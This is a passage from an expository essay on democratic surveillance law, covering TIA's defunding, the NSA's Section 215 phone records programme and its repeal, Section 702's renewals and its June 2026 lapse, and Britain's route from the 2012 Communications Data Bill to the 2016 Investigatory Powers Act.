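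These sums are small compared with the $169.2 million the Pentagon had requested for 2004, but ARDA's budget was secret, so there may have been other contracts. Topsail may not have lasted either. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that it was being cancelled for lack of funds, while two officials quoted in *TIA Reboots* (2006) called it the surviving core of TIA. They also thought it intruded less on civil liberties than the NSA's own surveillance. Nobody has shown that the NSA used either project to monitor Americans. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said the agency had not used the tools as part of his research, but that he couldn't speak for what else it did.

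Section 8131 explicitly authorised research on foreign intelligence tools, and the conferees said openly that the intelligence agencies could go on using them. The statute therefore doesn't support the claim, common in accounts from 2006, that the agencies defied Congress. Congress's refusal did narrow the work by ending the Pentagon's plan for a single system open to law enforcement, stopping the research on recognising people by their walk, and barring agencies from using the exempted tools on citizens at home.

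Closing the programme also set back privacy research, which supporters of the closure had not intended. DARPA had been funding a "privacy appliance", a device that would hide people's identities in commercial databases until the government had a court order, and keep a permanent record of each search. Harsha (2006), in *Total Information Awareness*, reports that this work lost its funding while much of the rest moved into classified budgets, where outside researchers could not question it. Harsha worked for the Computing Research Association, which had lobbied for the research to continue, so he had reason to stress the loss. National Journal also raised the possibility that ARDA had cut back the privacy technology in the prototype.

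Even Wyden could not find out whether Poindexter's projects had moved to the intelligence agencies. When he asked at a Senate hearing in February 2006, the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know, according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, asked to answer in closed session.

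### The phone records

When Congress voted in September 2003, the NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk for almost two years. The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, describes how the programme began. President Bush authorised the collection himself from late 2001, renewing his order every 30 to 45 days and bypassing the special court that Congress had created in 1978. The NSA took the metadata of nearly all calls that certain companies handled, including calls within the United States.

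In May 2006 the government moved the programme under the court's supervision, relying on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to ask the court to order a business to produce records relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. The government argued that the whole country's phone records were relevant because analysts could find an unknown contact only by searching all of them. After hearing only the government's lawyers, the court agreed, and it renewed its order about every 90 days. Until August 2013, no judge wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 permitted the collection.

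The Board concluded that Section 215 did not permit the programme, for four reasons. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. Treating every call in the country as "relevant" removed any limit the word imposed. The companies had to supply new records each day, although the law covered records they already held. And the law let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. The government had also argued that Congress accepted its reading by twice extending Section 215 without changing it. The Board rejected this, partly because the public had no way of knowing how the law was being interpreted. Two of its five members disagreed with the legal conclusion and with the recommendation to end the programme.

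In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and then, "Not wittingly." On 5 June the *Guardian* published a court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The government soon confirmed that the programme existed.

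### Two and three steps from one number

The NSA used the records for contact chaining, which means following calls outward from a suspicious number. An analyst started with a "seed", a phone number for which one of 22 officials had found reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to a terrorist organisation. The software then returned every number connected to the seed by a chain of up to three contacts. The NSA kept the records for five years, so a single call from years earlier could link two numbers.

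The Board illustrated the effect by assuming that each number has 75 contacts who are not already in the chain:

- one step from the seed: 75 numbers
- two steps: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers
- three steps: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

The NSA searched with just under 300 seeds in 2012. At three steps, 300 seeds would bring in 300 × 421,875, or about 127 million phone numbers, equal to roughly 40% of the American population. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Real chains grow more slowly where they overlap, since friends of friends often know each other, but faster where they pass through an airline's booking line or a popular pizza shop, which puts thousands of strangers within two steps of one another.

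The rule about suspicion applied only to the seed of each chain. From 2012 the court allowed the NSA to run the searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using names or numbers with no suspected link to terrorism, and could combine it with data from other programmes. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches. A person who had called the same dentist as a suspect's cousin therefore lost most of the protection that the rule seemed to give.

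### What the records yielded

From May 2006 to May 2009 the NSA sent the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers. These figures don't measure how useful the reports were. After Snowden's disclosures the intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which their surveillance had helped, most of them under Section 702, the law on foreigners' communications. Twelve involved the phone records, and the Board examined the classified material on each.

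The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which officials often cited, came to light because the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records added one previously unknown number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

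The strongest case was Basaaly Moalin's, in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between his number and one in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation, and in 2013 a court convicted Moalin and three others of sending the group money. None of them had planned an attack, and the Board thought that the FBI might have found the number anyway, because it had already come up in other investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that the bulk collection had been unlawful. The judges added that the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance to the case.

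Officials also argued that the programme was valuable for what it ruled out. In five of the 12 cases, the records indicated that a terrorist suspect or plot abroad had no telephone contacts in the United States, so investigators could concentrate elsewhere. Clapper proposed "peace of mind" as a measure of success. The argument is reasonable because a negative result can save hundreds of hours of work when an attack seems imminent. The Board accepted that such results had some value but doubted that they justified collecting everyone's records to identify cases that posed no threat to the country.

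Ruling out a link does not necessarily require bulk collection either. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September, had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000, and officials often said that the programme would have exposed him. The Board pointed out that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for any calls to or from it. The same kind of request would show if a foreign number had no American contacts. Several companies would take longer to answer than a central database, and some might have deleted older records. Speed is therefore the best remaining argument for a central database, but the Board found no case among the 12 in which it had produced a result that was otherwise unobtainable.

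Other officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The Board noted that the programme had given no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted bombing of Times Square in 2010.

### The repeal

President Obama reduced the chains from three steps to two in January 2014 and asked the court to approve each seed. In the Board's example, this cut the numbers reachable from one seed from more than 420,000 to 5,700. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled, in a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection. The judges did not decide whether the collection was also unconstitutional, and they left the programme running because Congress was about to act.

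Section 215 lapsed briefly under its sunset clause on 1 June 2015 because the Senate missed the deadline to renew it. On 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. Under the Act the phone companies kept their own records. The government had to name a specific person, number or similar term in every request and show the court reasonable suspicion, and it could obtain records no more than two steps of contact from that target. The Act also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue on important questions, as the Board had recommended. Bulk collection stopped at the end of November 2015.

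Congress had extended Section 215 routinely in 2010 and 2011. The section had the same kind of sunset clause then, and the phone records programme was already running, but the public did not know about it. By 2015 the public knew, and an appeals court had ruled against the government. This partly supports Bruce Ackerman's doubts about ordinary sunset clauses. An expiry date forces a vote, but legislators have little reason to vote differently if they or their voters don't know what the power does.

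The replacement programme collected far more than a simple two-step calculation suggests. According to the intelligence agencies' figures, it obtained about 434 million call records in 2018, involving some 19 million phone numbers, from orders on 11 targets. If each number had 75 contacts, two steps from 11 starting numbers would have reached about 63,000 numbers. A target may use several phones, and the records included duplicates, but duplicates alone cannot explain so large a gap. Numbers that thousands of people call probably account for much of it.

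In mid-2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had obtained under the new law, because phone companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive. It suspended the programme early in 2019. That August Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, wrote to Congress that the programme's intelligence value had not justified its cost and legal problems. In the same letter he asked Congress to make the legal authority for it permanent.

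The Board published its findings on the replacement programme in February 2020. The programme cost about $100 million from 2015 to 2019 and produced 15 intelligence reports, 13 of which repeated what the FBI already had. One of the other two led the FBI to look into a person and then drop the matter, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The Board found no deliberate abuse in either programme, but it criticised both for collecting a great deal of data that yielded little intelligence.

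Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020. Both chambers passed bills to extend it but could not agree on one text, and the effort failed in May after President Trump threatened a veto. He and many Republicans were angry about the FBI's errors in its surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. The phone records programme had already stopped and had little to do with the dispute. The lapse did not apply to investigations already under way, and the FBI could still obtain a particular suspect's phone records by other means.

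### Refusing in public, adopting in secret

Congress's 2003 refusal applied to a single named programme, so an agency could comply by closing the programme's office and continuing under other names the research that the exception allowed. The USA Freedom Act instead restricted a method, requiring a specific term for every request, whichever programme made it. That limit was harder to evade by renaming a programme, and it ended the daily delivery of everybody's phone records, but the replacement programme still collected hundreds of millions of records.

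Opponents of the two programmes also had different evidence. In 2003 they could read TIA's budget tables and contract announcements because it was unclassified, but once the surviving projects became secret they had nothing to object to. The phone records programme was secret until a leaked order gave the ACLU, a Verizon customer, proof that the NSA was collecting its records. Earlier lawsuits against secret surveillance had failed because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had watched them. Without the leak there would probably have been no ruling, and there might well have been a third routine extension.

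Public fear of terrorism does not explain when either programme ended. Congress stopped funding TIA two years after the attacks, when four in five Americans in Darren Davis's surveys still feared another. It ended the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015, a year after Islamic State captured Mosul. Fear explains the start of the phone records programme much better, since President Bush approved it within weeks of the attacks. But he did so without asking Congress, which had no chance to refuse, so the programme's start is not a case of a democracy changing its mind under threat.

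Rivalry with other states played almost no part in the public case for either programme. The closest thing to it was the founding of ARDA by the director of the CIA in 1998, when experts worried that the NSA was falling behind. According to Sniffen, they worried that it was falling behind private technology companies.

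## Section 702 and its expiry dates

The phone records programme ended partly because the law behind it had an expiry date. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the intelligence agencies value far more, also has one. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In June 2026 an expiry date passed without a renewal.

### How the collection works

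The 1978 Act required the government to get an individual court order to intercept messages on a wire inside the United States. By the 2000s many foreigners abroad used American email services, so the agencies needed an order to read messages between two foreigners merely because a company stored them in California. Section 702 removed that requirement for foreigners abroad.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the surveillance court, which can approve them for up to a year. The certifications describe the kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies want and come with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The director's office (ODNI) lists four approved subjects in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026): foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs.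 The court rejected the first drugs certification in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not state the stricter legal standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April.

Analysts then choose the targets without asking the court. A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have or exchange foreign intelligence. The analyst does not need to suspect a crime, so a foreign diplomat or oil executive can qualify. The analyst records the reasons and enters the target's phone numbers or email addresses. The government then directs an American provider to hand over the communications. A provider can challenge the directive before the court, which can punish a refusal to comply as contempt.

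ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. There were 606 targets under the parts of the Act that still require individual court orders. ODNI stresses that the law does not permit bulk collection, which is correct under the National Research Council's definition, though the targeted collection is on a very large scale.

Messages between Americans and targets enter the database. The agencies call this incidental collection because the American was not the target, although officials know it will happen. If the NSA targets an engineer in Karachi, it also gets his emails with a cousin in Ohio. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many Americans this affects, and the agencies may not know either. In 2017 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that a reliable estimate was not feasible.

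### Searching for Americans

Once the messages are in storage, an analyst can search them for an American's name, phone number or email address. The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, but it does not need a warrant. (Whether an AI system reading the stored messages is making a query is a separate question.) ODNI's figures for recent years are:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
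|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about Americans: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata alone, using Americans' identifiers | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| Search terms about Americans: FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

The FBI's years run from December to November. Its figure may overstate the number of people because one person can account for several search terms, and the FBI counts every search in a batch if any of them concerns an American. The figure most recently rose 34%, though ODNI describes the rise as slight. The FBI can search only the data of targets relevant to its own open national security investigations, about 3% of the total in 2025.

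The FBI's figure had been 119,383 in 2022. It had already halved by the time Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, though the largest proportional fall came afterward. One reason for the earlier fall is that from 2021 agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, whereas the FBI's systems used to include it by default.

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. They searched for people arrested in the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, crime victims, journalists and about 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In 2022 the surveillance court called the problems "persistent and widespread". Some staff misunderstood the rules rather than acting out of malice, but searching for the donors was a clear case of function creep.

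### Whether a search should need a warrant

Officials defend the programme first by its results. More than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to government figures quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. The Biden administration credited the programme with helping to recover a ransom that Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers and contributing to the strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. The briefing figure shows that analysts use the material heavily, but not how much they would lose under tighter rules. As far as the public record shows, neither example depended on searching for an American without a warrant.

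Part of the case for the searches themselves is legal. CSIS's *Section 702*, from a Washington security think tank, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it lawfully holds, just as an investigator of tax fraud can read a suspect's tax returns. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI query is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. Federal law generally requires a judge's order before investigators of non-tax crimes can get someone's tax returns, which weakens the analogy. A federal judge in Brooklyn also disagreed with the surveillance court, ruling in a terrorism case in December 2024 that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching for the defendant's messages, though she let the evidence stand.

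The practical argument is more persuasive. An agent with a tip often lacks probable cause and runs a search to find out whether the tip means anything. A search can also identify the victim of a foreign hacking attempt or show that a traveller merely shares a terrorist's name. The court might also struggle with the work, because 7,413 applications a year would be about 12 for every person now targeted under an individual order.

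ODNI's breakdown suggests that the real number would be smaller. In 2025, 3,934 of the FBI's terms concerned people it was already investigating, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, who could often be asked for consent. That leaves at most about 2,700 terms, or 36%, although the categories are estimates and the FBI began tracking them a month into the period. A warrant would matter most for people already under investigation. The FBI can open an investigation on less than probable cause, so some of those searches would not qualify for a warrant. Supporters of the requirement regard stopping such searches as its purpose.

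Critics argue that Section 702 lets the government get around the warrant requirement for Americans' communications. An agent needs a warrant to obtain an American's email from the provider, but not to search for the same email in the Section 702 database. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress in January that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that Congress should require a warrant or let the law expire. Every version of the warrant rule under discussion would protect only Americans, so foreigners' position would not change.

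### A different threat at each renewal

Section 702 originated in the fight against terrorism. After September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept the content of some international calls and emails without court orders, which the *New York Times* revealed in 2005. Congress responded with a temporary law in August 2007, the Protect America Act, which lapsed the following February, and then with Section 702 in July 2008. The House passed it by 293 votes to 129 and the Senate by 69 to 28. The sequence resembles a refusal followed by adoption, since Congress now allowed what the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 had forbidden, but the executive had broken the rule before Congress relaxed it.

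The 2012 renewal drew little public attention, and terrorism was still the main argument for it. Senators voted 52 to 43 against Wyden's proposal to make the agencies report whether they could estimate how many Americans' communications they had collected. Six months after the renewal became law, Snowden's leaks described the programme in detail.

By the next deadline, at the end of 2017, members of Congress knew what they were voting on. They first extended the law for less than three weeks in a temporary spending bill. The House then voted 233 to 183 against a replacement bill that would have required a warrant for searches, and passed a six-year renewal. When President Trump signed the renewal in January 2018, he credited the law with stopping "numerous plots against our citizens at home", according to a House Intelligence Committee report (2023). The renewal also required the FBI to get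 a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal investigations. By 2023 the FBI had never obtained one, though reviewers had found cases that required it.

China became prominent in the next renewal campaign. The committee's report quotes Matthew Olsen, a senior Justice Department official, warning in February 2023 that China was "ramping up its aggressive efforts to spy on Americans". Officials also cited ransomware and fentanyl. The House Judiciary Committee approved a bill with a warrant requirement, while the Intelligence Committee backed a rival bill without a general warrant requirement. Neither reached a vote before the December 2023 deadline, so Congress used the annual defence bill to extend Section 702 to April 2024.

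That April, 19 Republicans blocked the renewal bill after Trump, then a candidate, urged them to "KILL FISA". House leaders cut the renewal from five years to two to win them back. On 12 April the House voted on an amendment by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, to require a warrant for searches about Americans, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cybersecurity work. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favour. Speaker Mike Johnson voted against it, though speakers by custom seldom vote. A narrower Senate amendment, which would have required a warrant only to read the messages a search had found, failed 42 to 50. The Senate passed the bill shortly after the midnight deadline, according to *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*, an article published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

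The 2024 act tightened some rules and loosened others. It largely barred the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve its searches about Americans. It also permanently ended the collection of messages that merely mention a target, which the NSA had stopped in 2017. But it widened the range of companies the government can compel to help, which Goitein called dizzying, and added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence.

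Congress enlarged the power in response to fentanyl. Covering China, the main rival, required no comparable change in the definition because foreign governments were already among the approved subjects. Warnings about China may have helped defeat the warrant amendment, since any factor could have decided a tied vote, but no vote shows that rivalry enlarged the power.

### The Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose report on the phone records programme had helped to end it, reported on Section 702 twice. Congress created the Board in 2004 on the recommendation of the September 11 commission and made it an independent agency in 2007, but it did not have a full set of members until 2013. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. They can see classified records and publish findings, but cannot order an agency to do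 anything.

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found the core of Section 702 lawful and valuable. In September 2023 it again found the programme valuable, but its three Democratic members recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches about Americans, and its two Republican members disagreed. Congress did not adopt the recommendation, but supporters of the Biggs amendment could cite it against the claim that only people without access to classified information wanted a warrant requirement.

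In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, Republican Beth Williams, when a quorum requires three. Two of those removed sued and won in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Without a quorum the staff could finish existing projects and Williams could give advice, but the Board could not adopt formal findings or recommendations. ODNI cites a report the Board released that September on new privacy safeguards for intelligence work. It found that the agencies had successfully updated their policies and procedures, but that finding does not show whether analysts follow them.

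The Board had also lacked a quorum when Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, because presidents and the Senate had left seats empty. Vacancies can therefore stop an oversight body from working even if no one abolishes it.

### The lapse of 2026

The two-year renewal expired in April 2026. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had said in December 2025 that a warrant requirement was important, according to Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025). Trump had wanted to end the law in 2024. According to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), his White House now wanted Congress to extend it for 18 months without changes and argued that military operations made it especially necessary.

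Republican defections defeated both a five-year and an 18-month renewal in the House. Congress then extended the law to 30 April. Wyden could have delayed the extension in the Senate but did not object, because House colleagues had assured him that reform was more likely after a short extension than after expiry, KION reported.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against. The bill increased the penalties for misuse but had no general warrant requirement. Johnson had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency to win over Republican holdouts. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had said repeatedly that his chamber would not accept the ban, according to NPR's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). On 30 April both chambers agreed instead on a second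 short extension, to 12 June.

Wyden maintained that the government was abusing the programme under a secret interpretation of the law. In return, he got the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to write to the administration asking it to publish the court's latest ruling within 15 days. By early December the government still had not published it.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, to run the intelligence director's office, and Democratic support collapsed. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198. The 199 Democrats and 19 Republicans who opposed it had very different reasons (McKinnon, 2026, *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms*). The same day Trump picked Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, for the post, but Democrats also wanted a promise that Pulte would not serve even as acting director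 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House vote puts Section 702 on brink of lapse*). Wyden blocked two short extensions in the Senate. The House left for a 12-day recess, and the law lapsed at midnight on 12 June.

Collection continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, orders and directives already in force stay valid until they expire. The court had approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. Providers must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. The court set a precedent for this when it held that it could still enforce directives issued under the Protect America Act, which lapsed in 2008. Once the certification expires, the government will generally need an individual order, with probable cause, for each target whose messages it wants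 from an American provider. At 2025 levels, that would mean moving from a system with 350,000 targets to one that handled 606.

After the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, supporters of the law tried to renew it before the new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by Republican senator Mike Rounds to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The intelligence director, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress that delay would endanger American lives at home and troops abroad. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also pressed for a vote before January. On 12 November, *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the use of the defence bill. In *Establishment Dems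 Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and the anoni.net summary of 4 December reported no later decision.

### What the deadline does

Without an expiry date, Congress would probably not have voted on a warrant requirement, let alone come within one vote of adopting it. The government released the 2022 court ruling in May 2023, seven months before that year's deadline, so the record of misuse was public in time for the debate. The approval rules for FBI searches became law in 2024 as one of the concessions made to secure renewal.

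But a deadline also gives supporters a reason to avoid a full debate. Congress extended the law through a spending bill in 2017 and the defence bill in 2023, so members who wanted changes had to accept the extensions or vote against funding the government or the military. Warnings of immediate danger added to the pressure. McKinnon wrote in June that the approaching expiry left the nation vulnerable, although the March certification meant that little would change for nine months. That delay also made it less risky to vote against the extension, which may help explain why so many members did.

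The June vote suggests that the lapse was not simply a victory for privacy. Six weeks earlier, forty-two Democrats had accepted a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement. The difference in June was who would run the intelligence agencies. Trump's reversal since 2024 follows a similar logic. Both shifts fit Darren Davis's finding that trust in the government affects people's views on surveillance. The law's fate therefore depends less on the threat than on who is in office when it expires.

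Section 702 would have had a different history under Bruce Ackerman's proposal for rising majorities, which would require 80% of the vote to extend a long-running emergency. The House passed the law with 69% of the votes cast in 2008 and renewed it with 72% in 2012, 61% in 2018 and 65% in 2024, and the three-year bill of April 2026 got 55%. But Ackerman designed the rule for emergency powers lasting months, and applying it to foreign intelligence would let a small minority end a programme that most members think useful. As long as a simple majority decides, the choice of expiry date matters a great deal. Himes told *The Hill* in November that Congress should act before January because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702".

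## Britain's communications data law, blocked in 2013 and passed in 2016

Britain is the clearest case of a democracy that rejected a surveillance power and later enacted it. In April 2013 the deputy prime minister blocked a bill on communications data, the British term for metadata. In November 2016 Parliament passed a law that contained most of the bill's provisions and many others.

### The draft bill of 2012

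British phone and internet companies already had to keep certain records for a year, but people were moving to email and messaging services run from abroad, whose records the police often couldn't get. The draft Communications Data Bill would have let the home secretary order companies to keep any kind of communications data for a year, including logs of the websites each customer visited, but not the content of messages. British networks would also have had to store records of foreign companies' services, known in law as third-party data, as the traffic crossed their cables. A "request filter" would have let investigators search several companies' databases with a single query. Theresa May, then home secretary, called the plans sensible and limited, and presented them as measures against crime and terrorism.

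A committee of MPs and peers chaired by Lord Blencathra, a Conservative former Home Office minister, examined the draft. He called its breadth overkill in UK Parliament's *Report on the Draft Communications Data Bill published* (2012). His committee could find only three kinds of useful data that investigators lacked: which customer was using an internet address, which internet services a customer had used, and records held by foreign providers. The committee also accused the Home Office of giving "fanciful and misleading" evidence and expected the cost to far exceed the official £1.8 billion, according to LSE's *Joint Committee slams Home Office's Snoopers' Charter* (2012).

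The committee still saw a case for legislation, and early in 2013 the Home Office wrote a narrower bill, which it never published. Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, stopped that one too. On 25 April he said on the radio that a law requiring a record of every website people visited was not going to happen. His Liberal Democrats were the junior partner in a coalition with the Conservatives, which gave them an effective veto (Satter, 2013, *UK deputy leader*). Clegg promised only that no such law would pass while his party was in government.

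### Four days in July 2014

The existing duty to keep phone records came from a 2006 EU directive, which followed the bombings in Madrid and London. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland*, a case brought by the campaign group of that name. The judges accepted that retained data helps to solve serious crimes, but objected that the directive covered everyone, including people with no conceivable link to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access.

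The British government waited three months before the leaders of all three main parties, including Clegg, announced emergency legislation on 10 July. According to the law firm Penningtons (2014), the legislation reached Parliament on 14 July and became law on 17 July, and the government acted because it feared that companies would start deleting their records. David Cameron, the prime minister, also spoke of organised crime, paedophiles and the growth of Islamic State. Chris Bryant, a Labour spokesman, replied that the only emergency was the government's own delay and the approaching summer holiday (quoted in David Davis MP's *David Davis comments across the papers on the Government's emergency legislation*).

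The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act mostly continued an existing practice and did not cover website logs. It did extend British demands for help to foreign companies. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticised this expansion in *UK* (2014). Clegg and Labour obtained three concessions in return for the Act: 13 public bodies, including Royal Mail and the Food Standards Agency, lost the right to obtain communications data; the Act would expire at the end of 2016; and David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, would review all the surveillance laws. In 2020 ministers gave access back to at least three of the 13 bodies, the Environment Agency, the Pensions Regulator and the Civil Nuclear Constabulary.

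### The blocked bill and the enacted law

In 2015, another Act made companies keep the data that matches an internet address to a customer. Two of the three gaps the 2012 committee listed had therefore at least partly closed before the Investigatory Powers Act. That Act closed the third, the lack of records of which services customers used, and made many other changes.

| | Draft bill, 2012 | Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 |
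|---|---|---|
| Companies keep communications data for up to a year | Yes | Yes |
| Who orders them to do so | A minister | A minister, with a judge's approval |
| Records of internet services used | Yes | Yes, with extra conditions on access |
| Third-party data | Yes | No |
| Request filter | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies' bulk powers | Not mentioned | Yes |

The 2016 law included the records of internet services used that Clegg had specifically refused, now called "internet connection records". They show that a customer connected to a particular service, such as a bank or a messaging app, but not what the customer did there. Years after Parliament approved the records, Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, found that a trial had succeeded, but that costs were high and the national system was still at an early stage. He knew of no other European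 country, and none of Britain's close intelligence partners, that compelled companies to keep such records.

The government itself dropped third-party data from the bill while it was in the House of Lords, after strong opposition from British phone companies. This is the clearest case of a 2012 limit surviving. In 2024 Parliament made an exception for foreign phones roaming in Britain, whose call records were about to become inaccessible because networks were changing how they route calls.

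The largest difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that the Act gave MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies) four bulk powers. They could intercept traffic, acquire phone companies' records and hack devices, all in bulk, and hold "bulk personal datasets", which are databases such as travel or passport records that mostly cover people of no interest to the agencies. The agencies were already using all of these powers except bulk hacking. When the committee was debating website logs in 2012, MI5 had been collecting phone records in bulk for years under a vague clause in a 1984 telecommunications law. The government admitted this only in November 2015, on the day it published the new bill.

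### Why Parliament changed its mind

Terrorism is a weak explanation for the return of the website records provision. Four weeks after Clegg's veto, two Islamist extremists murdered a soldier, Lee Rigby, on a London street. Several politicians called for the bill to come back, but Clegg still opposed it. In January 2015, after the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris and seven months after Islamic State took Mosul, four peers tried to insert most of the 2012 bill into another one and had to withdraw their amendments.

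The coalition ended with the election of May 2015, in which the Conservatives won a majority and the Liberal Democrats fell from 57 seats to eight. Within three weeks the new government announced an investigatory powers bill. It published the draft nine days before the Paris attacks of November 2015, so the attacks cannot explain the decision to legislate, though they probably made the bill harder to oppose. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2016 by 444 votes to 69.

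Edward Snowden's disclosures, which began six weeks after the veto, help explain why the law also covered the bulk powers and why Labour voted for it, which the departure of the Liberal Democrats does not. According to Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), the leaks led to lawsuits, a tribunal indicated that some practices lacked sufficiently clear public rules, and the government accepted that it had to be more open. It could then legislate for the practices or stop them. Three official and expert reviews in 2015 agreed that the powers were vital but that the law was a mess. The expiry of the 2014 Act set a deadline, and anyone voting against the new bill risked ending the retention of phone records altogether. Publicity forced a debate, as it had over the American phone records, but Britain made the secret collection lawful instead of ending it.

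### Two approvals and one commissioner

Before 2016 a minister alone signed interception warrants. Under the Act, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must also approve a warrant before it takes effect, an arrangement officials call the double lock. An urgent warrant can take effect at once, but the judge must decide whether to approve it within three working days and can order the agency to destroy what it has collected. The judge reviews whether the minister's view that the warrant is necessary and proportionate was lawful, which is a less demanding test than deciding the matter afresh. One Investigatory Powers Commissioner, with inspectors and technical staff, replaced several separate watchdogs.

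It is hard to tell how strict the double lock is in practice. When Anderson asked in 2023 about renewals of warrants for bulk personal datasets, the agencies told him that neither a minister nor a judge had ever refused one. The judges may approve everything, or the agencies may drop weak requests before anybody else sees them. The effort involved suggests the latter, since MI5 typically took more than three months to add a new warrant. Unlike the American board that lost its quorum, the British commissioner cannot stop working without halting the agencies' work, because they need a judge's signature to act.

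### Anderson's test of the bulk powers

Labour had pressed for an independent review of the bulk powers before the bill's final stages, and Anderson carried it out in the summer of 2016. His terms of reference covered only whether the powers worked and whether other methods could have achieved the same results. He had to let Parliament decide whether the powers were proportionate and what safeguards they needed.

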